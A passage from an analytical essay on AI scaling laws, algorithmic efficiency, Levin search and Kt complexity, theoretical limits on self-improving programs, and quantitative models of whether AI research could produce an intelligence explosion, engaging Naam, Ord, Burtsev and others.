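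Much of the paradox comes from this measure of accuracy. If the floor is 1.82, accuracy cannot exceed 1/1.82, or 0.55, and Chinchilla had already reached 0.51 in 2022. All later improvements, including future ones, would have to fit into the remaining 9%. People who use both old and new models would not describe the difference as that small. Ord is right that further reductions in loss are very expensive, but this does not show that further abilities are also very expensive.

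Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to *Intelligence = log(Compute)* by the blogger just a tourist. If so, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. This is compatible with a power law. When the reducible loss falls as a power of computation, the number of times it has halved grows with the logarithm of computation, so Altman's rule amounts to measuring intelligence by the number of halvings.

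A more detailed argument from 2026 tries to show that the logarithm is the natural scale. It runs roughly as follows:

1. On a typical test, models go from 10% to 90% correct during about one tenfold increase in effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better methods. Plotted against the logarithm of effective computation, the scores form a symmetrical S-curve.
2. Psychologists find similar S-curves when they plot people's chances of answering a question correctly against IQ. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 50 IQ points.
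3. A tenfold increase in effective computation is therefore worth about 50 IQ points, though anything from 25 to 100 is plausible.
4. Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take 18 such increases, or 10¹⁸ times as much effective computation.

By the same reasoning, running costs rise more slowly than training costs. The best model size grows with the square root of training computation, so 50 more points would make each token a little over three times as expensive.

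The evidence for the exchange rate is thin. Test designers choose how hard their questions are, and models take longer to go from 10% to 90% on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. The width of the curve may therefore reflect the test more than the models. On one set of IQ-style tests, models gained only 15 to 20 points a year between 2024 and 2026, although effective computation, by the argument's estimate, grows about tenfold a year. IQ was designed to rank people, and nobody knows what a score of 1,000 would mean.

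The S-curve is not evidence for a logarithmic relationship either. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% raises the odds of success from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. If this takes ten times the computation, the odds grow roughly as the square of computation, and doubling them takes only 44% more computation. As with Elo ratings in chess, the same results show steeply diminishing returns on one scale and increasing returns on another.

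People usually want finished work from an AI system, and the system's value can jump when it becomes reliable enough to use. Scaling laws for text prediction cannot determine where those jumps occur.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. Gopher's training took about 5 × 10²³ operations. According to the corrected formula, a model that used Chinchilla's balance of size and data could have reached the same loss with half as many. It would have had about 45 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, so running it would have taken about a sixth as much compute. The gain came from research on how to divide a compute budget and required no change in hardware.

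Developers can also use more computation in training so that the model needs less when it runs. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized loss for a fixed amount of training computation, so their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more computation, but running it would take half as much. The smaller model would use less computation overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. The price of using a model can therefore fall even if creating it has not become cheaper.

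A model's low price can also exclude the cost of earlier work that somebody else paid for. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, whose outputs provide much more information per example than ordinary text. The small model is cheap to train and run, but it couldn't exist without the expensive one. Its users save money, but this doesn't show that the next advance at the frontier will be cheap.

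An estimate of algorithmic progress, such as "methods become three times as efficient every year," has to state the scale at which it applies, because a new method's advantage can grow with the amount of computation. Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls with computation C as C^(−1/6) and a new method's as C^(−1/5), and that they are equally good with one unit of computation. With 100,000 units, the new method does as well as the old one would with a million, a tenfold advantage. With ten billion units, the advantage is a hundredfold. Someone who tested the new method only on small models would conclude that it hardly helped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks how much of future progress will come from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and how far gains from more computation can be separated from gains from better algorithms.

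### Why progress per year is not a cost function

Two well-known measures track the abilities of new models directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the same two models index scores of 125.8 and 150. GPT-5's horizon is about 60 times as long as GPT-4's, while its index score is 19% higher, so how many times as capable it is depends on the measure.

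Both measures have other limitations. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. It also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May the strongest model it had tested had reached that limit. The index has an arbitrary zero, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 19% more capability than a score of 126. Neither measure includes what a model cost to train or how much computation it used on each task.

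Even a perfect measure of ability, tracked over time, would not show how much computation a given improvement takes when methods stay the same. Suppose that over one year the best model's reducible loss halved, while developers used five times as much computation for training. One explanation is that methods stayed the same and the exponent for computation is 0.43. Another is that the exponent is 0.178, as on the corrected Chinchilla formula, so that halving the loss takes 49 times as much computation, and better methods made up the remaining factor of about ten. Both explanations fit the year's results exactly, but if research stopped and developers again used five times as much computation, the loss would halve again under the first explanation and fall by only a quarter under the second.

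If spending and methods kept improving together, more years of the same data would not help much to separate their effects. That would require training old designs with new budgets and new designs with old budgets, and few people will pay for a very large model that they expect to be obsolete. A model may also do better on longer tasks partly because its developers let it use more computation to reason about each one, which further complicates the comparison.

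Spending and better methods also influence each other. Larger budgets pay for more experiments, which lead to better methods, and a new method may make further spending worthwhile. A steady trend in ability could therefore end if either money or ideas ran short, and no one could tell from the trend which was about to happen.

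## Universal search and the cost of finding an intelligent program

Scaling laws describe the resources a training method needs, but researchers have to find the method first. A training method is a program, and so is the model it produces. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that can find any program whose answers a computer can check, without any insight into the problem. Its running time is a useful baseline for the effort research takes, because it is how long the search would take if researchers knew nothing about the problem.

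### Levin's universal search

Levin search works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that runs in phases:

1. Write every possible program as a string of bits, using a code in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. In phase i, run every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l) steps, where l is the program's length.
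3. Check each answer that comes out, and stop at the first correct one.
4. If there is none, start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Each added bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The code in step 1 ensures that the shares sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

Suppose a 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,024 steps, including the check. The search gives it that many steps in phase 30. By then the search has used at most about two billion steps, or two million times as many as the program alone. In general, the search takes 2ˡ times as long as a program of l bits, to within a small factor.

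Levin search is slower than the best program by a factor that depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so both running times grow at the same rate as inputs get larger. If P equals NP, Levin search already solves every satisfiable 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, although nobody knows which program would produce the answers.

The constant factor makes this useless in practice. A 1,000-bit program is 125 characters long, about two lines of text, but its constant factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer that had done a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would now be in about phase 118. It would have run programs of at most 15 characters, and it would have run the longest of those for only a step or two.

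### Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXI

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the huge factor with 5. It also works on problems whose answers are hard to check, because it looks for a proof that a program is correct instead of checking each answer. It divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% listing all possible proofs and picking out those that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
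- It spends 10% calculating these time limits for the input at hand.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

If a program p provably solves the problem within t(x) steps on input x, Hutter's algorithm needs at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

steps, where s(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit t(x), and c and d do not depend on x. The exponential cost is now in c and d. If the proof is L bits long, c is more than 2ᴸ, because the algorithm has to go through all the shorter proofs first. A 10,000-bit proof would fit on a page, but reaching it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

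Chedid's *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) states a bound proportional to L² × t(x), with no exponential term. But a search that lists proofs by length has to go through about 2ᴸ of them to reach one of length L, so the bound seems to leave out the time needed to find the proof.

Hutter illustrated his theorem with matrix multiplication. If the method with exponent 2.25 that an OpenAI model found in October 2026 has a formal proof, then Hutter's algorithm has had the same exponent since 2002. But nobody could have discovered the new method by running Hutter's algorithm, so even an algorithm with the best possible growth rate can be no help to research.

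Hutter applied the same idea to general agents. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be generating its environment, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version. Before each action, this version runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and follows the one that estimates the highest reward. A program is eligible only if a proof of limited length shows that it never overestimates its expected reward.

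This agent does at least as well as any such program, but each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. According to his earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent would outplay any chess program that relies on brute force within the same limits. But it would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as long per move to match a 1,000-character chess program.

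### Kt complexity

A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong forum post, wrote that the best general agent could be written in a few hundred lines of C. Such a program would be useless because it would never finish running. A measure of how hard an intelligent program is to find therefore has to count its running time as well as its length.

Levin's Kt complexity does this. For an object x, such as a string of bits or another program,

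Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ t(p),

where p is any program that produces x, l(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. The 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives its output a Kt complexity of at most 20 + 10 = 30, which is also the phase in which Levin search reaches it. Levin search thus needs about 2 to the power Kt(x) steps to produce x. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, counts only the length of the shortest program and ignores how long it runs.

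Another reader objected that the logarithm makes time almost irrelevant, because a search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, while the program may take several kilobytes. The reader suggested adding the running time instead of its logarithm. That would suit someone who already has the program. For someone who has to find it, adding one bit to the program's length doubles the work, and so does doubling the running time, so the logarithm puts length and time on the same scale.

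Kt complexity is still an incomplete measure of the difficulty. Any sufficiently intelligent program would do, so the relevant number is the lowest Kt complexity among all of them, which nobody knows how to calculate. The search also needs a way to recognise a good program. A developer can run a program on a thousand test tasks with a time limit and count the successes, even though Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is intelligent. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy treats the theorem as an obstacle. He also raises the more practical difficulty that nobody has good tests for intelligence far above the human level.

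### The argument that intelligent programs are hard to find

*Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that there is a significant probability that people cannot design artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch. The argument has five main steps:

1. A generally intelligent program would be a "magic wand", because one could hand it any other problem. Mathematics tends to rule out such things. For example, no single algorithm can prove every provable theorem.
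2. One ideal method of learning tests every program that might explain the data. If each program may run for T steps, this takes on the order of T × 2ᵀ steps, but it becomes feasible for a computer that can solve NP-complete problems at once.
3. Finding the most intelligent program of a given length therefore probably takes time exponential in the length, and intelligent programs probably have high Kt complexity.
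4. Evolution found one anyway, by extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe this happens somewhere, and only there is anyone around to notice.
5. People will therefore have to copy the difficult part from the human brain and can improve only the rest.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two, because a good program may be easy to find even if finding the best one is intractable. In Max-3SAT, for example, setting the variables by coin flips meets 7/8 of a formula's conditions on average, although doing reliably better is NP-hard. The post acknowledges that nobody needs the best program, and in the comments its author called the reasoning "handwaving".

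Step 4 relies on an observation-selection effect. If intelligence arose on only one planet in 10³⁰, everyone who asked about its origin would still live on that planet. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to find, which weakens Guerzhoy's argument that human minds would have been exponentially unlikely if the task were intractable.

The post tests this idea against the timing of evolution. If a lucky step has the same tiny chance of happening in every million years, then among the planets where it happens before life becomes impossible, it is equally likely to have happened early or late. If human intelligence had appeared almost as soon as the other necessary traits were in place, that would suggest the step was easy.

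The post explains the rapid change from chimp-like ancestors to humans by dividing intelligence into a hard module, which appeared once by luck, and an easy one, which natural selection then quickly adapted to it. Its best candidate for an earlier easy trait is hands, which it dates to 100 million years ago, and it expects trees to last another 600 million years. On these numbers, a lucky step would come this early about one time in seven. The dates therefore don't rule out luck, but they barely support it, because the post added the two modules to make the dates fit. The author later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

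### A bound from trained networks

Language models provide a partial test, because we know a program that produces each of them: the training code. If that code may read the training data, then

Kt(model, given the data) ≤ length of the training code + log₂(training computation),

apart from a small constant. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 850 times as many as Chinchilla's, adds only 89 bits. Repeating it a thousand times would add ten more. If the code and everything it depends on take up one megabyte, the total is about eight million bits. The finished model may have a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, so the bound is two million times smaller than the model itself.

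Nearly everything that makes a large model hard to write down therefore comes from the data and from computation that developers can buy. The bound doesn't show that the training code was easy to find, because it counts the code's length but not the decades of research, including failed experiments, that produced it. Even if someone could shorten the code to 1,000 characters, Levin search would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps to find it.

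Researchers succeeded because they did not search blindly. Checking each step of a long solution saves an exponential amount of work. For example, a 1,000-bit program built from 100 separately tested ten-bit pieces takes at most 102,400 attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Given the tests, such a program has a low Kt complexity, because a short search routine finds it quickly. The difficulty of the next advance likewise depends on its Kt complexity given everything researchers already have, such as code, theory and experimental results, and nobody can measure that complexity in advance.

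Experience can also change the order of the search. If past successes shorten the description of a promising program from 1,000 bits to 50, the factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 10¹⁵. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), which uses Levin search to define a notion of time for systems meant to solve any task, cites earlier work that emphasises learning as a way to save time. That work also notes that solutions generally share no algorithmic information, so experience with one task may not help with an unrelated one.

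People wrote most of the text used to train language models, so a defender of the LessWrong argument could say that training copies the hard module from human brains through their writing. In that case, language models would not show whether anyone could design general intelligence from scratch. But if one accepts that language models are general enough to count, their existence refutes the post's practical conclusion that people would have to reverse engineer the brain, probably in a government project on the scale of Apollo.

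AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it learned without human games. Short code and a feasible amount of computation were enough to produce a program that plays superhuman Go, so such a program has fairly low Kt complexity even without data. A similar result for a system that learned a wide range of skills without human data would be strong evidence against the hard module.

### Why general predictors must be complex

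A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) appears at first to set a lower limit on the length of the code. The theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one, with unlimited data and computation. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

The proof uses diagonalization. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong about every bit of this sequence, although the program that generates it is only a few lines longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits. Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough.

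The sequences responsible for this limit are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one whose output matches those bits. The limit therefore doesn't prevent a short program from learning anything people might realistically want to predict. But this predictor would need about 10⁶⁰ steps after only 100 bits, so, like Levin search, it is too slow to be practical.

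Legg's limit also applies to the learner's code before training, not to what the learner has stored afterward. The theorem does not rule out a megabyte of training code that can learn all sequences with complexity up to nearly eight million bits.

In any consistent formal system, there is a complexity beyond which no one can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. Otherwise, a short program could list proofs until it found one and then output the predictor, giving a short description to a predictor that must be complex. Legg estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Language model development is already largely experimental.

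### Limits on programs that improve themselves

Yampolskiy describes a proof by Matt Mahoney that seems to show that little self-improvement is possible. Suppose a program writes its successor, which writes the next one, and so on with no outside input. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can reproduce version n by running the sequence. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so a million revisions add at most about 20 bits of Kolmogorov complexity. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

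The mathematics is sound, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ability. *Complexity and Intelligence*, another LessWrong essay, points out that random noise has the highest complexity, while a program of a few hundred bits might simulate a universe in which civilisations arise. AlphaZero, for example, goes from random moves to superhuman play during training, yet its complexity barely grows if its random numbers come from a short seed.

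Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction, arguing that if a program could rewrite itself to solve a new problem, it could already solve that problem, because the rewriting would be part of the solution. An untrained AlphaZero would already count as a superhuman player by this definition, because it can train itself to become one. The definition ignores how long a program takes to solve a problem, and the purpose of self-improvement is mostly to reduce that time.

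*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a careful version of this type of limit. Lu considers all yes-or-no tasks that programs can solve with unlimited time and memory and access to some resource, such as a database or a teacher. A program that keeps revising itself, including the part that makes the revisions, can never solve a task outside this class, because one fixed program could simulate the whole process.

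Lu's theory treats outside data as an additional resource. A finite training set cannot enlarge the class of problems a program can solve, since a programmer could copy the data into the program. An outside source could enlarge the class only if it answered unlimited further questions and no program could compute its answers. The theorem thus rules out a self-improving program that decides whether any given program halts. It doesn't distinguish the chess program Stockfish from one that would need billions of years to choose a move, and Lu states that it doesn't limit practical improvement.

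Lu's experiments show improvement within the class. A program had to learn parity rules on 12 bits by asking a teacher for labels, and it needed 12 answers however it chose its questions. After the typical inputs changed, a version that revised its way of choosing questions could be certain of 50% of the labels, on average, before it had finished asking, compared with 9% for a version that could not revise itself. A standard method that picked the best next question reached 53% with much less computation.

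*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, collects several results that depend more on data and resources. Tom Schaul argues that a system that receives nothing from outside can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Hector Zenil argues that computation alone cannot keep language models improving without limit when they are trained on their own output, and that they must also continue to receive signals from outside or learn to build symbolic models.

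Training each model on the previous model's texts can lose facts. If a fact appears in 1% of those texts and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains it, and nothing in the loop can then restore it. A program that checks proofs or keeps score in a game can prevent some of this damage, because it rejects errors without new human data. But it cannot supply facts that depend on observation, such as how a new drug affects patients. Limits on closed systems therefore matter much less for mathematics and games than for medicine.

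The remaining results concern physical and economic resources. According to Chen and colleagues, Jafari and co-authors link capability growth to hardware and other available resources, and derive conditions under which physical limits rule out runaway growth in a finite time. Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI laboratories to estimate whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computation. It can under one of their models, but not under another that accounts for the size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

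## Ramez Naam's argument that smarter minds are ever harder to design

Research on AI is unusual because its product can help with the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge added in 1993 that each generation of machines might arrive sooner than the last. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the difficulty of the research rises from one design to the next. The science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) that the difficulty rises too quickly for an explosion.

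### Where the 70% comes from

Naam began with chemistry. Chemists still cannot exactly simulate anything with more than a few electrons, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computation than it did in the 1950s. Even their fastest approximate methods take time that grows as N², where N is the size of the system. Naam supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original version of his argument, in which he concluded that an AI system twice as intelligent as its makers could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself."

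The 70% figure is 1/√2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a designer with twice the ability can produce a design √2 times as intelligent in the same time. The makers produced the AI system, so a system with twice their ability should produce a successor about 1.41 times as intelligent as itself. Dividing by √2 instead of multiplying turns this gain into a loss. Naam's site now has a corrected version, in which the successor is 40% more intelligent, the next is 19% more intelligent again, and all the gains together amount to one doubling.

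These numbers follow from a simple model in which the makers have an intelligence of 1, their AI system has an intelligence of 2, and every designer works for the same length of time. A designer of intelligence I can then design a system with an intelligence of up to 2√I. The intelligence of successive systems rises towards 4, the level at which a system can design only its equal.

Gwern Branwen objected to the 70% figure, arguing that an AI system could copy itself and have a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. The same objection removes the ceiling in the corrected version. There, a system at level 4 spends all its time reinventing its own design, but if it starts from a copy, it can spend that time on improvements. The table compares the two cases, with quadratic difficulty in both.

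| System | Each designer starts from scratch | Each designer builds on the last design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Limit | 4 | None |

In the right-hand column, the gain per generation approaches 2. Even in the left-hand column, the limit of 4 comes from the deadline, because giving every designer twice as long would raise the limit to 8.

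Naam's 2014 follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence levelled off whenever the difficulty of designing smarter minds grew clearly faster than linearly. Gwern guessed that the spreadsheet gave each generation a fixed amount of computation, and pointed out that one could just as well ask how much computation each further doubling of intelligence takes. That amount rises steeply, but a system that can obtain more computers need not stop improving.

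### Growth when research accumulates

A cleaner model treats research as a running total. Suppose reaching level I takes a total effort of Iᵏ, so that k = 2 means quadratic difficulty. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research and that a system at level I supplies I units of effort a year. The total effort then grows at the rate I:

d(Iᵏ)/dt = I

The left side equals k × Iᵏ⁻¹ × dI/dt, so

dI/dt = I²⁻ᵏ/k.

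For k = 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to the level, which gives exponential growth. For k = 2, the rate is constant. For k below 1, the rate rises faster than the level, and the formula gives an infinite level after a finite time. The table starts from level 1, and in its last row the total effort is e^(I − 1).

| Total effort to reach level I | Growth | Level after 10 years | Level after 100 years |
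|---|---|---|---|
| √I (k = 1/2) | Runaway | Infinite after one year | – |
| I (k = 1) | Exponential | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| I^1.5 | As the square of time | 19 | about 1,200 |
| I² | In a straight line | 6 | 51 |
| I³ | As the square root of time | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Exponential in I | Roughly as the logarithm of time | 4.6 | 7.4 |

Cubic difficulty exceeds exponential difficulty for the first few levels, just as n³ exceeds 2ⁿ for small n. Progress has no ceiling in any row. Naam was therefore right that quadratic difficulty prevents an explosion in this model, but wrong that it ends progress.

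Economists usually describe the same relationship with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Doubling the input multiplies Iᵏ by 2 and I by 2^(1/k), so r = 1/k. If difficulty is quadratic (k = 2), r is 0.5. Runaway growth requires r above 1.

The table leaves out growth in hardware and budgets, just as Baumbart's chart left out hardware improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose these resources grow exponentially at a rate g. If people do the research, capability grows at the rate g/k. If AI systems do it, and their effort is proportional to their capability as well as to these resources, capability grows at the rate g/(k − 1) for any k above 1. With quadratic difficulty (k = 2), the feedback doubles the growth rate from g/2 to g, where it stays.

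### The example of Intel

Naam also argued that superhuman minds already exist in the form of companies. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Yet the time it took for the number of transistors on a chip to double, a trend known as Moore's law, stayed roughly constant.

Chip research did get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping chip density growing at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that is only a little over four doublings of researchers, and chip density doubled about 20 times in the same period. By this rough measure, r was about 5, far above the threshold for runaway growth.

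Faster chips did not lead to runaway growth, because chips did little of the research. A processor twice as fast does not replace half the engineers in a design team. To include this in the model, suppose that effort grows as Iᵐ instead of I. Runaway growth then requires m to be larger than k, or m × r to be above 1. For Intel, m was close to zero, so we can learn little from Intel about a system that could do the engineers' work.

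In a February 2014 reply to Naam, the science fiction writer William Hertling agreed that an explosion within days or weeks was unlikely, but noted that software can spread to every suitable computer. If the first human-level system needed 10,000 computers and Moore's law continued, the same system would need only 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The effort available for research could therefore grow ten-thousandfold even if no system became more intelligent than the first. Naam's comparison of one AI system with the whole team that built it makes sense only while there is a single such system.

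### What a unit of intelligence is

Whether the difficulty is quadratic depends on how one numbers the levels. On the scale J = I², level 2 becomes 4 and level 3 becomes 9. Reaching J then takes a total effort of J, so the difficulty is linear. Linear difficulty would give exponential growth if a system at J supplied J units of effort a year, but it supplies only √J. After ten years it reaches J = 36, the same machine as I = 6 on the old scale. Relabelling changes the exponent but not the date on which each machine appears.

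A claim about how hard it is to design intelligence is therefore meaningful only if the scale for intelligence is defined independently of that difficulty. Naam defined such a scale in his follow-up post, where he treated intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development. On this scale, a system at level 2 does twice as much research in a year as a system at level 1. How much work it takes to get from level 1 to level 2 is an empirical question, and the N² of chemistry is irrelevant to it because N there counts parts of a physical system.

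The definition also means that a test score can't be put into the formula. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about current measures. As with IQ, the distance between points on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the assumptions behind it, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The post adds that AI developers' choices influence which tests exist and how models do on them, so the faster progress since 2024 in both the index and METR's time horizons might reflect a shared flaw in measurement rather than two independent confirmations.

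Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a scale that avoids some of these problems. He fixes a set of research tasks, a standard of performance and the prices of resources, then measures the factor by which the lowest cost of doing each task has fallen. Capability x is the weighted average of the natural logarithms of these factors. If three equally weighted tasks each cost $100 at first and later cost $50, $25 and $12.50, the geometric mean of the reductions is fourfold and x rises by ln 4, or about 1.4. The value of x depends on the tasks chosen, and Burtsev does not present it as a universal measure of intelligence. But it has a unit, and it is based on the work that produces better AI systems.

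### Runaway growth and the time a generation takes

CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, notes that Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it applies when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity. In the model above, this happens only when k is below 1. A quantity that grows exponentially, however fast, is still finite on every date.

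Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", asked in 2013 whether a system could keep getting good returns from using improvements in its thinking to make further improvements. In the model, the question is whether k is below 1. He pointed to human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years with no obvious slowdown. He took this as a sign that returns to better brains were not falling steeply. But natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains grew, so the evolutionary record provides no evidence about the feedback from better thinking to further improvements. Brain size is also a poor measure of research ability.

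Runaway growth also requires ever shorter generations. With k = 1/2, the first doubling takes 107 days, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. The 21st takes two and a half hours, in which the system would have to find an improvement, test it and train a successor.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that models inspired by economists make this kind of growth look easier than it is because they neglect the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Ord also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, a level that is squared every six months goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in two years, but remains finite on any later date.

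Hertling had estimated the generation time in 2014. Suppose an AI system that fills all the available computers tries 1,000 ideas one at a time, each taking ten hours of training and two hours of testing. One round of improvements then takes 1.4 years. The system could shorten the round by predicting which ideas will fail, or by testing them on smaller models, but some delay would remain. A minimum generation time rules out reaching infinity, which is physically impossible anyway, but it still allows very fast progress, as the example of repeated squaring shows.

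Gwern similarly argues that an intelligence explosion could matter without being unlimited. Good and Vinge claimed only that intelligence would end up well above the human level. In his example, a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat, but neither gap in intelligence seems that large. Humans still took over most of the planet despite these diminishing returns.

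### Elasticities and the hardness of the frontier

Economists measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply them to algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability. They distinguish two effects of a 1% gain in efficiency on the pace of further gains:

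- The gain makes the next ideas easier or harder to find.
- It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find new ideas faster. Multiplying the elasticities of these two steps gives the strength of what the paper calls the core feedback loop.

If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress speeds up without any increase in researchers or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If they add up to exactly 1, growth is exponential. If they add up to less than 1, growth fades unless people keep adding resources. With quadratic difficulty, the model above has an elasticity of −1 for finding ideas and +1 for the core loop, so the total is 0, well below the threshold of 1.

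Cunningham and colleagues allow elasticities to change. The core loop may weaken if research comes to depend on something that AI systems cannot supply, such as human judgement about which problems are worth pursuing. Experiments and the AI systems that plan them both need computers, and training may also run short of data or computation. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, contrary to what Good supposed, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the automated researchers improve.

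By the paper's rough calibration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and by a factor of 4 at 15%. They conclude that the feedback loop was not strong enough in September 2026 but seemed to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will be strong enough soon.

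The 9% figure deserves less confidence than the framework around it. It depends on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, and an engineer who writes code three times as fast does not make the whole laboratory progress three times as fast. The calculation also has the unit problem, because it assumes that every point on the index adds the same percentage to research productivity.

Burtsev arrived independently at a similar threshold, which he borrows from the study of epidemics. His reproduction number is

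R = χa/σ,

where a is how strongly an increase in capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain which survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the hardness of the frontier. Hardness is the rate at which direct progress becomes less productive as capability x increases, when feedback plays no part. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. In the model of the previous pages, with x as the logarithm of I, the hardness is simply k and R is m/k.

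Spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change R, so the speed of progress doesn't prove whether improvements feed on themselves. An R above 1 can also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the current way of building AI has a limit at x = 1, and the hardness is 2/(1 − x), which rises from 2 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.8. If χa stayed at 5, R would begin at 2.5 and fall below 1 once x passed 0.6. Growth would look explosive for a while and then slow down, until a new approach moved the limit.

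Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none does so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two equal laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.6, but the two together have an R of 1.1. An estimate for a single company could therefore leave out feedback across the industry.

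### Naam's reading of the laboratories' data

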